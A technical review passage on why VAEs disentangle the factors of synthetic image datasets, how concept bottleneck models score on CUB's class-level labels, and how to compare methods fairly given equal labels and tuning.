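to the squared reconstruction error. The VAE could reduce this error by shrinking the noise, but the KL term charges about $-\tfrac{1}{2}\log \sigma_j^2$ for each code in use. For a given total charge, the product of the variances is fixed, so the model can only decide how to share out its precision. It does best with little noise on codes that change many pixels and more noise on the others.

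Rolínek and colleagues illustrate this with a decoder that turns two codes, $x$ and $y$, into three pixels with values $4x+y$, $-3x+y$ and $5x-y$. Changing $x$ by one unit changes the pixels by a squared distance of 4² + 3² + 5² = 50, while changing $y$ by one unit gives only 3. Noise in the codes therefore adds $50\sigma_x^2 + 3\sigma_y^2$ to the expected squared error. If the product of the two variances is 1, this error is smallest, at about 24.5, when $\sigma_x^2 \approx 0.24$ and $\sigma_y^2 \approx 4.1$.

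Rotating the codes by 45 degrees changes the squared lengths to 30.5 and 22.5. The lowest possible loss more than doubles, to 52.4, because both codes now matter about equally and the model can no longer encode one of them less precisely. Without noise, the decoder could draw exactly the same images before and after the rotation.

The loss depends on the product of the lengths of the pixel changes. Two pixel changes form the sides of a parallelogram, and rotating the codes does not change its area. For a fixed area, the product of the side lengths is smallest when the sides are perpendicular. The original codes in the example are close to this optimum, and a slightly different rotation would lower the loss to about 23.2.

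Principal component analysis (PCA) also finds perpendicular directions in data, beginning with the one along which the data vary most. Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021) prove in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures* that, under a simplified objective, a VAE with a linear encoder and decoder finds the same axes as PCA. For non-linear networks, the theorem of Rolínek and colleagues shows only that the directions are perpendicular around each image, and it assumes that every code in use has little noise. The extension to "local PCA" is an informed guess, which the experiments on altered images test.

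In the standard datasets, these directions resemble the factors. In 3dshapes, changing the wall hue alters only wall pixels, and changing the floor hue only floor pixels. Two changes that share no pixels are always perpendicular. The factors also differ in how much of the image they affect, so the VAE's training loss favors encoding them separately. If two perpendicular changes had the same length, rotating their codes would not increase the loss.

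### Changing the images but keeping the factors

If this explanation is right, a faint pattern that changes the local directions should be enough to stop a VAE from disentangling the factors. A VAE adds little noise to the codes it uses, so the reconstruction error from that noise depends on how the images change over a short distance. A faint pattern can greatly alter those small changes while hardly affecting how any one image looks.

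Zietlow and colleagues let a network find such patterns:

1. They trained β-VAEs on the original images with several seeds, and picked the models with the highest and the lowest MIG. Both kinds of model could reconstruct the images, but the low-scoring ones mixed the factors.
2. They froze the encoders and trained another network to turn an image's factor values into a pattern to add to that image. This network's objective rewarded patterns that made the images easier to reconstruct from the entangled codes and harder to reconstruct from the disentangled ones.
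3. They added the patterns to the whole dataset and trained new models on the result.

The alteration changed each pixel by at most 0.1 in dSprites and 0.175 in 3dshapes, on a scale from 0 to 1. Every image kept its factor values, and the pattern depends only on those values, so the alteration introduced no new factor.

The experiment compared five methods on the altered images. Four are VAEs: β-VAE, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE and SlowVAE. SlowVAE learns from pairs of consecutive images, on the assumption that few codes change between them. The fifth method, permutation contrastive learning (PCL), learns its codes by training a classifier to tell real pairs of consecutive images from randomly matched ones. The control was another copy of each dataset with random pixel noise of the same maximum size as the alterations. The table gives the mean MIG over ten seeds.

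| Method | dSprites: original | dSprites: altered | dSprites: noise | 3dshapes: original | 3dshapes: altered | 3dshapes: noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| FactorVAE | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| SlowVAE | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| PCL | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

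On 3dshapes, the alteration cut every VAE's score by more than half, while random noise of the same size did not lower the scores. After the alteration, β-VAE and FactorVAE scored close to the 0.06 that a plain autoencoder, which has no preferred axes, scored on the original images. The patterns used in the alteration came from β-VAE models but also lowered the other VAEs' scores, which suggests that all four VAEs rely on the same structure.

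The dSprites results are less clear. FactorVAE did worse with random noise than with the designed pattern. Zietlow and colleagues explain that dSprites images differ little from one another, so noise can hide weaker factors such as rotation.

PCL's scores hardly changed. It has no decoder and adds no noise to its codes, so it has no reconstruction loss that a rotation could lower. The factors still produced most of the variation between images, and PCL could still find them. PCL uses information about time, which β-VAE lacks, but so does SlowVAE, whose score on 3dshapes fell from 0.53 to 0.13. Information about time alone therefore doesn't explain PCL's stability. PCL is the only method of its kind in the experiment, so it is too early to conclude that methods other than VAEs are generally stable.

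The size of the drop also depends on which score is used. For β-VAE on 3dshapes, the disentanglement part of DCI fell from 0.73 to 0.43, much less than MIG did, and to 0.56 with random noise. Retuning each method's main hyperparameter on 3dshapes mostly didn't restore the MIG. Very strong regularisation restored some of it, but those models had begun to shut down codes, and the researchers discarded runs with fewer active codes than factors.

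### Pixel distance as a guide to the factors

*Overlooked Implications of the Reconstruction Loss for VAE Disentanglement* (Michlo, Klein and James, 2022) starts from the same noise but looks at distances between whole images. When the noisy codes of two images overlap, the decoder sometimes reconstructs the wrong one. This mistake adds little to the reconstruction loss if the two images are similar pixel by pixel, so training moves similar images close together in the latent space. Michlo and colleagues call the reconstruction loss between two images their *perceived distance*. They usually compute it as the mean squared difference between pixels.

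A moving square shows how this distance can reflect changes in a factor. The example is an 8 by 8 pixel white square on a black 64 by 64 image, with eight possible horizontal positions. A shift of one pixel changes 16 pixels, eight at the front edge and eight at the back. A shift of eight pixels or more leaves no overlap, so it always changes 128. The table gives the number of changed pixels for different spacings between the positions.

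| Spacing between positions | Neighbouring positions | Two positions apart | Three apart | Seven apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 16 | 32 | 48 | 112 |
| 2 pixels | 32 | 64 | 96 | 128 |
| 4 pixels | 64 | 128 | 128 | 128 |
| 8 pixels | 128 | 128 | 128 | 128 |

Suppose a VAE arranges the eight positions along one code, and noise sometimes makes it draw a neighboring position on that code instead of the correct one. With a spacing of 4 pixels, each mistake produces 64 wrong pixels if the code follows the true order (1, 2, 3 and so on), but 128 if it follows the order 1, 3, 5, 7, 2, 4, 6, 8. Training to reduce this error therefore favors the true order. With a spacing of 8 pixels, each mistake produces 128 wrong pixels in both orders, so reducing this error no longer favors the true one.

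The same happens if the square can also move vertically. Moving it one pixel right and one pixel down changes 30 pixels, almost the sum of the two separate moves (16 + 16). Squared distances add up like this when changes are perpendicular, so the distances fit the principal-component account as well. With a spacing of 8 pixels, every move changes 128 pixels, whether it is horizontal, vertical or both, so the pixel distances give no evidence of two factors.

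Michlo and colleagues measured these distances in the standard datasets and found that images with similar factor values usually had similar pixels. Averages over random pairs that differ in only one factor also show how unequal the factors are:

| Factor in 3dshapes | Average distance | Factor in dSprites | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall hue | 0.112 | y position | 0.058 |
| Floor hue | 0.109 | x position | 0.056 |
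| Object hue | 0.042 | Scale | 0.025 |
| Shape | 0.021 | Shape | 0.021 |
| Scale | 0.018 | Rotation | 0.017 |
| Orientation | 0.012 | | |

The order for dSprites matches earlier work in which a β-VAE learned position first and rotation last as its capacity grew. In Cars3D, pixel distances correspond less closely to the factors, which may help explain β-TCVAE's low score on that dataset in the comparison by Jung and colleagues.

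Michlo and colleagues built XYSquares to remove the match between pixel distance and factor distance entirely. Each image contains a red, a green and a blue square of 8 by 8 pixels, and each square can take eight horizontal and eight vertical positions, spaced 8 pixels apart. This gives six factors, which people could easily name, and 8⁶ = 262,144 images. Moving one square changes 128 of the 12,288 colour values, an average distance of 0.0104, however far it moves.

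Both β-VAE and Ada-GVAE scored far lower on XYSquares than on the standard datasets, even at the best of 16 hyperparameter settings. The result for Ada-GVAE is more surprising because it has weak supervision from image pairs, but the proof that such pairs are enough for disentanglement doesn't cover squares that jump from one position to the next. Each setting had only one run, so the evidence supports the large gap between datasets but not fine comparisons between the two methods.

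Michlo and colleagues then restored the match in two ways. They reduced the spacing from 8 pixels to 1, and the scores rose as the squares began to overlap. Separately, they kept the original images and added a loss term that compares blurred versions of the image and its reconstruction. The blur covers 63 by 63 pixels, so even distant squares overlap somewhat, and closer ones overlap more. The added term raised the scores of both methods considerably.

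Changing the loss is the more convincing test because the images and factors stayed the same. But it isn't a general remedy. The researchers chose a blur because they knew that position was what mattered, and they acknowledge that adjusting the loss this way is a form of supervision.

### Where the explanations differ

Both explanations attribute a VAE's success to noisy codes, a pixel-by-pixel loss and factors that suit that noise and loss. They differ on what regularisation contributes. Michlo and colleagues think researchers have focused too much on it. In their account, regularisation only makes the codes overlap, and the distances between images explain the rest of the VAE's success.

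Distances alone can't explain why the axes line up with the factors, because rotating the latent space leaves every distance between codes unchanged. Michlo and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that VAEs disentangle by accident. The diagonal posterior explains the alignment, but only if the factors differ enough in their effect on the pixels. Wall hue and floor hue in 3dshapes have nearly equal effects on average, as do the two positions in dSprites. Averages over a factor's whole range don't show what happens around a single image, but the linear argument gives little reason to expect a VAE to separate factors with such similar effects.

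The two altered datasets also test different things. In XYSquares, a VAE can't infer the order of the positions from pixel distances. The altered 3dshapes keeps the large-scale variation and changes only the local directions. Zietlow and colleagues didn't use XYSquares, and Michlo and colleagues tested only VAEs, so although PCL did well on altered 3dshapes, we don't know how it would do on XYSquares.

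### Newer methods

Neither study includes diffusion-based, quantised or flow-based methods. The argument about Gaussian noise on the codes doesn't apply directly to quantised methods, which restrict each code to a small set of values, or to diffusion-based methods, which generate images by removing noise step by step. But many of these methods still learn by comparing pixels, so pixel distances could guide them too, and a high score on the standard images can't show whether they do.

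*From Core to Detail* (Galperin and Köthe, 2026) introduces entropy-ordered flows. A flow is a network that can run exactly backwards, so the same network serves as encoder and decoder. These flows have a penalty that is zero only when the pixel changes produced by varying each code are all perpendicular to one another. The penalty is designed to give the flow the same preference for perpendicular changes that VAEs have by accident.

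The flow was tested for disentanglement on the standard dSprites and 3dshapes datasets. With the weaker of two penalties, its MIG equalled β-TCVAE's on dSprites (0.26) but was lower on 3dshapes (0.17 against 0.31). With the stronger penalty, it had the best DCI on 3dshapes, 0.52 against 0.42. The method depends directly on perpendicular pixel changes, so the altered datasets of Zietlow and colleagues would be an obvious next test.

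In their one test on modified images, Galperin and Köthe shuffled the pixels of face photographs, using the same shuffle for every image, and the flow found the same features as before. This shows that the features don't depend on which pixels are neighbours. But a fixed shuffle doesn't change the distances and angles between images in pixel space, so both explanations predict this result, and it can't replace a test on altered data.

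*Beyond Uniform Local Isometry and Topology*, by Gupta, Gao and Tolooshams (2026), shows that the match between changes in pixels and changes in factors can vary even within a simple synthetic scene. Changing an object's hue affects its whole area, while changing its size affects only a band along its edge. Making the object four times as wide therefore doubles the effect of hue relative to that of size, and no fixed rescaling of the two factors removes this difference.

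FactoMap arranges example images on a grid whose shape the researcher supplies, for instance a cone with hue running around its circumference. On its developers' own dataset, the best single FactoMap coordinate had a normalised mutual information with hue of 0.89, against 0.67 for the best β-VAE code, which covered only part of the colour circle. The two methods didn't have equal supervision, because FactoMap gets the shape of the factor space in advance.

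### Might real images have the same structure?

A method has to prefer some axes, and a preference that suits real images would be a strength. Zietlow and colleagues used a network to generate patterns that mislead the methods, so these patterns are unlikely to appear in photographs. The drop in scores shows that VAEs depend on the local structure of the images. Zietlow and colleagues leave open whether real images have that structure too.

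Results on faces give the objection some support. Galperin and Köthe trained their flows on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, and counted the features that reappeared when they changed the seed. The flow reproduced about 121 features and the best VAE about 16. Some of these features correspond to things people would name, such as head pose, eye gaze and glasses. Methods that favour perpendicular pixel changes can thus find recognisable attributes in real photographs, at least when the images are small (28 by 28 pixels) and show a single kind of object.

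A feature can reappear in every run without matching a true factor. Ordinary PCA reproduced about 653 components on the same faces, but PCA reproduces its components by construction, whatever they mean. Galperin and Köthe aim for features that repeat across runs because nobody knows the true factors of a photograph, and they describe their interpretations of those features as tentative.

In the toy photographs of SmallNORB, by contrast, lighting affects pixel distance much more than the category of toy does. Michlo and colleagues found that two images that differ only in lighting are on average 0.0531 apart, almost the same as two random images (0.0535), while two that differ only in category are 0.0113 apart. A VAE that follows pixel distance will therefore prioritize lighting, although most people would care more about whether the toy is a car or an animal. It is also likely to give low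 priority to small but important details, such as a bone spur in a knee x-ray.

Whether the preference is useful therefore depends on the images and on which attributes people need. Anyone with some labelled images can measure this before training by comparing pixel distances between pairs of images that differ in one attribute with distances between random pairs.

### Repeating the ranking on an altered copy

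The coincidence matters for a benchmark if removing it changes the ranking of the methods. A researcher can check this by training every method again on a copy of the dataset altered to remove it, with the same factor values, number of seeds and tuning effort. Training them on another copy, with random noise of the same size as the alteration, shows how much of any change comes from poorer image quality alone.

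In the 3dshapes scores of Zietlow and colleagues, β-VAE comes first on the original images and PCL fourth of five. With random noise, no method overtakes another. On the altered images, PCL comes first and β-VAE fourth, and five of the ten pairwise comparisons are reversed. The three reversals that involve PCL are the most reliable, because the gaps between the VAEs on the altered images are small compared with their variation across seeds.

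If the benchmark includes concept models, the altered copy needs one more control, because the added pattern depends on the factor values and a network trained on labels could use it as an extra clue. The researcher should train an ordinary supervised classifier on each copy and confirm that it predicts the factors equally well on both. If a VAE then falls behind a CBM only on the altered copy, its score on the original depended on convenient properties of that dataset, since the altered images still contain the information it needed.

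## What the labels in bird and face photographs can support

Most research on concept bottleneck models uses photographs that people have labelled, often the same ones. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) counts the datasets used in 123 papers published since 2020. Of these papers, 72 use CUB (birds), 22 use AwA2 (animals) and 21 use CelebA (celebrity faces). The table lists the seven most common datasets and the faults that Skirzyński and colleagues found in their concepts.

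| Dataset | Content | Examples | Concepts | Papers | Noisy labels | Missing labels | Subjective concepts | No clear use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | birds | 11,788 | 312 | 72 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| AwA2 | animals | 37,322 | 85 | 22 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| CelebA | faces | 202,599 | 40 | 21 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| SkinCon | skin lesions | 3,230 | 48 | 15 | yes | no | yes | no |
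| Derm7pt | skin lesions | 2,022 | 7 | 10 | no | no | yes | no |
| CheXpert | chest x-rays | 224,316 | 14 | 7 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| OAI | knee x-rays | 36,369 | 10 | 6 | could not check | yes | no | no |

"No clear use" means correcting a concept would serve no obvious practical purpose. For example, one common CelebA task uses a face's other attributes to predict whether it is attractive. It is hard to think of a decision that a corrected prediction would improve.

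The medical datasets have a clearer purpose, but their labels have gaps too. In OAI, radiologists assessed most of the concepts only in participants who had reached a certain disease grade in at least one knee. Koh and colleagues followed earlier work and set the missing values to zero, so a zero for "bone spur" can mean either that a radiologist found none or that no radiologist checked.

Results from 72 papers on one dataset are not 72 independent pieces of evidence, because any fault in the labels affects them all in the same way. Repeating the experiment averages out random errors, but not errors in the labels. If methods can score well on those labels by using a shortcut, each new method that uses it looks like progress.

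Conclusions can also depend on the dataset. A reader who saw only Koh and colleagues' results on birds, and not their results on knee x-rays, might think that using concepts always lowers accuracy.

### How CUB got its concept labels

CUB has about 59 photographs of each of its 200 species. For every photograph, a crowdworker marked 312 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, as present or absent, and rated the certainty of each answer from 1 (not visible) to 4 (definite). The dataset also records the positions of 15 body parts.

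The attribute labels are noisy because each one comes from a single person with no expertise in birds. Some options are also hard to tell apart. Koh and colleagues mention that one annotator may call a belly red and another rufous (reddish brown).

To reduce the noise, Koh and colleagues replaced the image-level labels with class-level labels in two steps:

1. For each species and attribute, they took a majority vote. If annotators marked black wings in more than half of the crow photographs, every crow photograph got the label "black wings".
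2. They then kept only the attributes that were present in at least 10 species after the vote, which left 112 of the 312.

All photographs of a species now have the same 112 labels, so the dataset contains at most 200 different label vectors. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that this is an approximation, because a branch may hide the wings, males and females may differ, and young birds may not look like adults.

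### Perfect concept accuracy from a lookup table

With class-level labels, a model can predict every concept correctly without detecting any of them. Suppose a dataset has ten photographs of each of two species. The table gives the number of photographs in which annotators marked each concept, and the label after the majority vote.

| Concept | Species A: marked | Species A: label | Species B: marked | Species B: label |
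|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red belly | 7 of 10 | present | 2 of 10 | absent |
| Long beak | 4 of 10 | absent | 9 of 10 | present |
| Striped wing | 6 of 10 | present | 3 of 10 | absent |

A network that recognises the species from the head alone can output the three labels assigned to that species. It gets all 60 labels right (three for each of 20 photographs), even in photographs where the belly and wings are hidden. A network that reproduced the annotators' answers for each photograph would match only 43 of the 60 labels (72%), so concept accuracy would rank it below the first network.

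A model that guesses the species and looks up its concept labels can score well on concepts even if it often picks the wrong species, because similar species share most of their labels. The joint model of Koh and colleagues named the wrong species for 19.9% of photographs and had a concept error of 3.1%. A lookup with the same species error would have the same concept error if the species it confused differed in about 17 of the 112 concepts. The joint model's concept accuracy is therefore consistent with a lookup, but doesn't show that the model uses one.

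### How much the true labels say about species

*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) compares the class-level labels with the original annotations for the same 112 concepts. The two agreed for about 82% of image–concept pairs. Agreement was only 84% among the pairs annotated with the highest certainty, about 55% of the total, so annotators' uncertainty is not the main cause of the disagreement.

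In almost two thirds of the disagreements, the annotator had marked a concept as present but the class-level label was "absent". Hidden body parts would cause the opposite disagreement, so the majority vote is a more likely cause. It removes any feature found in only a minority of a species, such as the plumage of one sex, and removes a colour if annotators split their answers between several similar options.

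Saralajew and colleagues argue that a model that followed the visible evidence would agree with the class-level labels about 82% of the time, and that much higher scores require cues to the species. The CBM they trained on class-level labels scored 95%. However, the 82% also includes annotators' mistakes, so a perfect observer might agree with the class-level labels more often. Their results give some support for this. A CBM trained on the image-level labels matched those labels for 80% of pairs, but it matched the class-level labels, which it had never been given, for 84%.

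Saralajew and colleagues then tested how well the concepts identify the species. They trained three kinds of classifier on the image-level annotations instead of the photographs, so mistakes in predicting concepts couldn't affect the results. The best classifier, a small neural network, was correct for 37.5% of test images, compared with 0.5% for random guessing. Papers commonly report accuracies above 70% for CBMs and CEMs on CUB, so the annotated concepts alone don't explain those models' accuracy.

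Saralajew and colleagues treat 37.5% as a reference value, not a ceiling. The annotations contain errors that make species harder to identify, and yes-or-no labels leave out details that a network can legitimately use, such as the exact shade of a brown wing. The classifiers also had only about 24 training examples per species. A model with 45% accuracy could therefore be using only its concepts, but a model with 70% accuracy is worth checking for other information it uses.

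### Restricting the model to small patches

Saralajew and colleagues looked for the source of the extra accuracy by limiting how much of the photograph each concept score could depend on. They compared ResNet50, a standard network whose features depend on most or all of the image, with BagNet, whose features each depend on one small square patch. BagNet's score for a concept is the score of the patch that matches it best.

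Each network was trained on the class-level concept labels, without species labels, and then frozen. A linear classifier was fitted to predict the species from the 112 concept scores alone. The classifier's accuracy measures how much information the scores contain about the species. The images were 224 by 224 pixels, so even the largest patch covered only about 2% of the image.

| Each feature depends on | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from concept scores |
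|---|---|---|
| most or all of the image (ResNet50) | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

Restricting the features to patches of 33 by 33 pixels cut species accuracy from 72% to 43%, close to the reference value. Much of the species information in ResNet50's concept scores therefore seems to come from evidence that doesn't fit in a small patch.

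Some of that evidence is legitimate, because nobody could judge a bird's overall shape from 2% of a photograph. BagNet also differs from ResNet50 in more than patch size, so Saralajew and colleagues don't treat the drop as an exact measure of the species information that comes from outside the relevant body part. The match with the reference value is loose. When they trained the same patch model on image-level labels, species accuracy was 25%, and they count both 25% and 43% as within a band around 37%.

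Two further variations changed the training or the architecture:

- Training the patch model on species and concepts together raised species accuracy from 43% to 55% but lowered concept accuracy from 90% to 71%. The species labels pushed the scores away from the concepts they were supposed to represent.
- Saralajew and colleagues had suspected that species information also enters when all concepts share one feature vector. In their experiment, however, sharing a vector lowered species accuracy, from 72% to 65% for ResNet50 and from 43% to 21% for the patch model. They attribute this to their scoring rule, under which one vector can't match several different concepts at once.

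In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) give a more extreme example of accuracy without meaningful concepts. They studied models that take their concepts from a list of words instead of human annotations. In some of these models, one matrix turns image features into concept scores and a second turns the scores into classes. The product of the two matrices is a single linear classifier on the image features, so the choice of concepts may hardly matter. With random strings of letters as concepts, such models reached more than 85% accuracy on ImageNet100, a dataset of everyday photographs. The CBMs that Koh and colleagues trained on CUB are not linear in this way, but the same caution applies to treating their accuracy as evidence that they use the concepts.

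### Where concept predictors look

If a model has learned "striped wing" as a person understands it, its score for that concept should depend on the wing. Researchers can check this using CUB's body-part positions.

Saralajew and colleagues used the 33-pixel patch model because each of its scores can be traced to a single patch. For every concept that the model correctly predicted as present, they measured whether that patch lay within about 34 pixels of the correct body part. They left out cases where the part was hidden or the annotator was unsure. The table gives the proportion of patches within that distance.

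| Body part | Trained on class-level labels | Trained on image-level labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head and bill | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Body | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Wing | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Tail | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Leg | 0.03 | 0.04 |

The model trained on class-level labels predicted body, wing and tail concepts mostly from the head. The head is a good indicator of the species, and with these labels the species determines every concept. Image-level labels weakened this shortcut, but results for tails and legs remained poor. These parts are small and easy to miss because the patches are centred on a grid with steps of eight pixels.

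This is the audit's best evidence that the labels cause part of the problem, because the two models share an architecture and differ only in their labels. It also means that small patches are not enough to ensure that a score is based on the right part of the image, since they limit each score to one region but that region can still be the wrong one.

The test doesn't work for ordinary CBMs and CEMs, because their scores can't be traced to a patch. Saralajew and colleagues therefore also blurred the body part that a concept refers to. If the concept's score depends on that part, blurring it should lower the score more than blurring something else.

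For the patch model, trained on class-level labels, blurring the right part lowered the concept score by an average of 0.44 on a scale from −1 to 1. Blurring an unrelated part lowered it by 0.28, and blurring a random area by 0.08. For a CEM, whose scores run from 0 to 1, the drops were 0.034, 0.031 and 0.017. The CEM's concept scores fell almost as much when an unrelated part was blurred as when the right part was. But blurring the right part changed the CEM's species prediction in 19% of cases, so a user who inspected the concept scores would often find no reason for the change.

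The raw drops in the two models' scores are not comparable because the scores are on different scales. A probability close to 1 also changes very little even when the network's underlying score changes a lot. Comparing the right part with an unrelated part within the CEM avoids the first problem and reduces the second.

Earlier studies using other techniques suggest the same. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* used saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel affects an output. In its examples, predictions of "wing pattern" depended on the whole bird, and predictions of "leg colour" didn't depend on the leg. This happened with both joint and independent training, so the influence of species labels on the concept predictor can't be the only explanation. The evidence is limited to a few images, and the researchers doubt that saliency methods suit concept models.

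Saralajew and colleagues summarise three larger tests:

- Huang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared the location of each concept's strongest response with the annotated body part. Most concepts of standard CBMs failed the test, whichever of eight image networks the CBM was built on.
- Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, masked parts of CUB images. Concept accuracy changed by at most 3.5 percentage points, whether they masked the relevant region or an irrelevant one. They tested CEMs and ProbCBMs, a variant that represents each concept by a probability distribution.
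- Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*, deleted the region that a concept refers to. The concept scores kept 87–90% of their value. These were label-free CBMs, which don't use human concept labels, so class-level labels can't be the only reason why models look in the wrong place.

The methods of measurement have different weaknesses, so their agreement is fairly strong evidence that a model can have high concept accuracy on CUB without having found the concept in the image. Nearly all of this evidence comes from bird photographs, however, and it doesn't show how often the same thing happens with x-rays.

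### What disentanglement methods would need

A disentanglement benchmark needs a complete list of the factors that vary between images. CUB and CelebA have lists of attributes, but their photographs also differ in background, lighting, camera angle and much else that nobody labelled.

An incomplete list of labels can make a representation look better or worse than it is. A code that carries only the background matches no label, so it looks useless even though it has separated a real factor. If another code mixes background with wing colour, it looks pure because only wing colour is labelled. This problem doesn't arise with dSprites and 3dshapes, where the known factors fully describe every image.

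Photographs also lack a generator that can change one factor and keep the rest fixed. Some disentanglement scores need images made this way, and so does the usual method of making training pairs for Ada-GVAE. Searching the photographs for suitable pairs doesn't solve the problem, because two faces whose labels differ only in "smiling" will still differ in many unlabelled ways. In CUB with class-level labels, two photographs of the same species always have the same concept labels, while photographs of different species usually differ in several.

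Scores that need only a table of codes and labels, such as MIG and DCI, can still be computed, but the form of CUB's labels affects them. CUB splits an attribute such as back pattern into separate yes-or-no concepts for "solid", "spotted", "striped" and so on. A single code that followed back pattern perfectly would help to predict all of these concepts, and DCI would penalise it for predicting several "factors". Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that the concepts in CUB are also strongly correlated, so VAEs have the same difficulty here as with correlated synthetic factors.

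### Comparisons that remain useful

CUB, AwA2 and CelebA can show which of several models classifies images best if the models have the same labels and training conditions. This ranking alone does not show whether the models use the concepts, and small differences in accuracy mean little. In the audit, the species accuracy of a CBM trained on image-level labels had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points across three seeds.

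Researchers can also use the photographs to measure how much a representation from either family of methods reveals about the labelled attributes. They can train the same kind of classifier to predict these attributes from a VAE's codes and from a CBM's concept layer. This measures whether the information is present, not whether each factor has its own code.

For this comparison, image-level labels are better than class-level ones, despite their noise, because a species lookup can't reproduce them perfectly. The same applies to any other dataset where all images of a class share one set of concept labels. Accuracy also needs a second measure, since most concepts are absent from most images and a model can score well by predicting "absent" too often. One option is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen image with the concept gets a higher score than one without it, where 50% is chance.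 On CUB's image-level labels, the CBM in the audit had higher concept accuracy than the patch model (80% against 75%) but lower AUC (64% against 70%).

CUB is most informative when researchers change one thing about a model, such as whether it trains on class-level or image-level labels, and use the body-part positions to check whether its concept scores then depend more on the relevant part of the bird. They could include a VAE in a similar test by blurring the wing in a photograph and measuring how much this changes the wing colour that a classifier predicts from the VAE's codes. This test would not need a generator or a complete list of factors, but it would cover only concepts tied to a particular body part.

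## Giving each method the same labels, tuning and number of runs

Even on a well-chosen dataset, one method can score higher because it had more labels, a larger network, more tuning or luckier random seeds. Researchers need to control for these differences before training, because it is hard to work out afterwards how much each one contributed to a score.

In an example comparison, researchers test three methods on 3dshapes: β-TCVAE, which trains on images alone; Ada-GVAE, which trains on pairs of images; and a joint CBM, which trains on concept and task labels. The researchers have labels for 1,000 images, about 0.2% of the dataset. They also have one labelled test set, which they use only for the final scores of all three methods.

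### Counting the information each method uses

The CBM needs concept labels for training. The two VAEs train without them but need some afterwards, both to teach a classifier which codes indicate "red object" and to help the researchers choose β. If the researchers don't count these labels, the VAEs may end up with more supervision than the CBM. One solution is to set aside 200 of the labelled images for choosing settings and let each method use the other 800 as it needs.

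| Information | β-TCVAE | Ada-GVAE | Joint CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images without labels | all training images | all training images | none |
| Pairs known to share factors | none | as many as the researchers supply | none |
| Concept labels for training the model | none | none | 800 |
| Concept labels for reading out the codes | 800 | 800 | none |
| Task labels | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| Concept labels for choosing settings | 200 | 200 | 200 |
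| Pretrained network | none | none | none |

The task labels add no information here, because the class is an exact function of the concepts and every image with a task label also has concept labels. If the CBM also got task labels for the rest of the dataset, each one would add up to 3 bits of information, given eight classes, about the concepts of an otherwise unlabeled image. Pretraining also adds information from the images and labels used in it. If the CBM starts from a pretrained network, the VAE encoders should start from the same one.

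The first row of the table favours the VAEs, which learn from hundreds of thousands of images while the CBM learns from 800. That is reasonable, since unlabelled images are usually easy to get, but if the VAEs win, the reason may be a better objective or just more images. A fourth method that uses both labelled and unlabelled images, such as a CBM whose encoder was first trained as part of a VAE, would separate the two explanations. Locatello and colleagues similarly point out that anyone who has labels could also train with them, so an unsupervised method then has to compete with semi-supervised and fully supervised ones.

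Bits offer a common unit for all this information. A label that gives all six factor values of a 3dshapes image carries

$$3\log_2 10 + \log_2 8 + \log_2 4 + \log_2 15 \approx 18.9 \text{ bits.}$$

Labels for six yes-or-no concepts carry at most 6 bits per image. An image pair, although called "weak supervision", can carry more. If the two images differ in exactly one factor, the second must be one of 51 images out of 480,000, which is worth about 13.2 bits. Ada-GVAE can also draw new pairs throughout training. At 64 pairs per step, it uses 6.4 million pairs in 100,000 steps.

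But bits don't measure how much work annotation takes. The 3dshapes generator supplies all 18.9 bits automatically. A person could name an object's shape (2 bits) at a glance, but would struggle with its orientation (3.9 bits), because neighbouring settings are only about 4 degrees apart. Labelling a bone spur as present or absent (1 bit) takes a radiologist, while two neighbouring video frames may show, without any annotator, that most of a scene stayed the same. Counting bits can show that one method had far more information than another, but not how many pairs should count as equal to one label.

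### Equal labels, equal cost or several budgets

The simplest design gives every method the same 1,000 labelled images. It suits someone who already has a fixed set of labels and wants to know which method makes the best use of them. It suits Ada-GVAE less well, because that method learns mainly from pairs of images rather than labels. Making the pairs from the labelled images would be strictly fair but would leave very few useful ones, since only about 53 of the 499,500 possible pairs would be expected to differ in exactly one factor.

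Methods that use different kinds of labels can be compared by giving each the same amount of annotation time. Suppose an annotator needs 30 seconds to label all six factors of an image and 5 seconds to confirm that two images differ in only one respect. The 1,000 labels then take 30,000 seconds, a little over eight hours. If Ada-GVAE gets 400 labels for readout and tuning, 18,000 seconds remain, enough to confirm 3,600 pairs.

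These prices are invented, and they leave out the cost of finding the pairs. An annotator drawing pairs at random would find that only about one in 9,400 differs in a single factor. Pairs taken from video, however, may cost almost nothing. Comparing methods at equal cost is closest to the choice a practitioner has to make, but the researchers should state their prices and check whether different prices change the ranking.

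The third design repeats the comparison at several label budgets, such as 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000, and plots a curve for each method, as Kazhdan and colleagues did for some of the methods they compared. A VAE might lead at 100 labels and a CBM at 10,000, and a test at only one of those budgets would miss the other result. Readers can also use the curves to weigh each method's scores against what labels would cost them.

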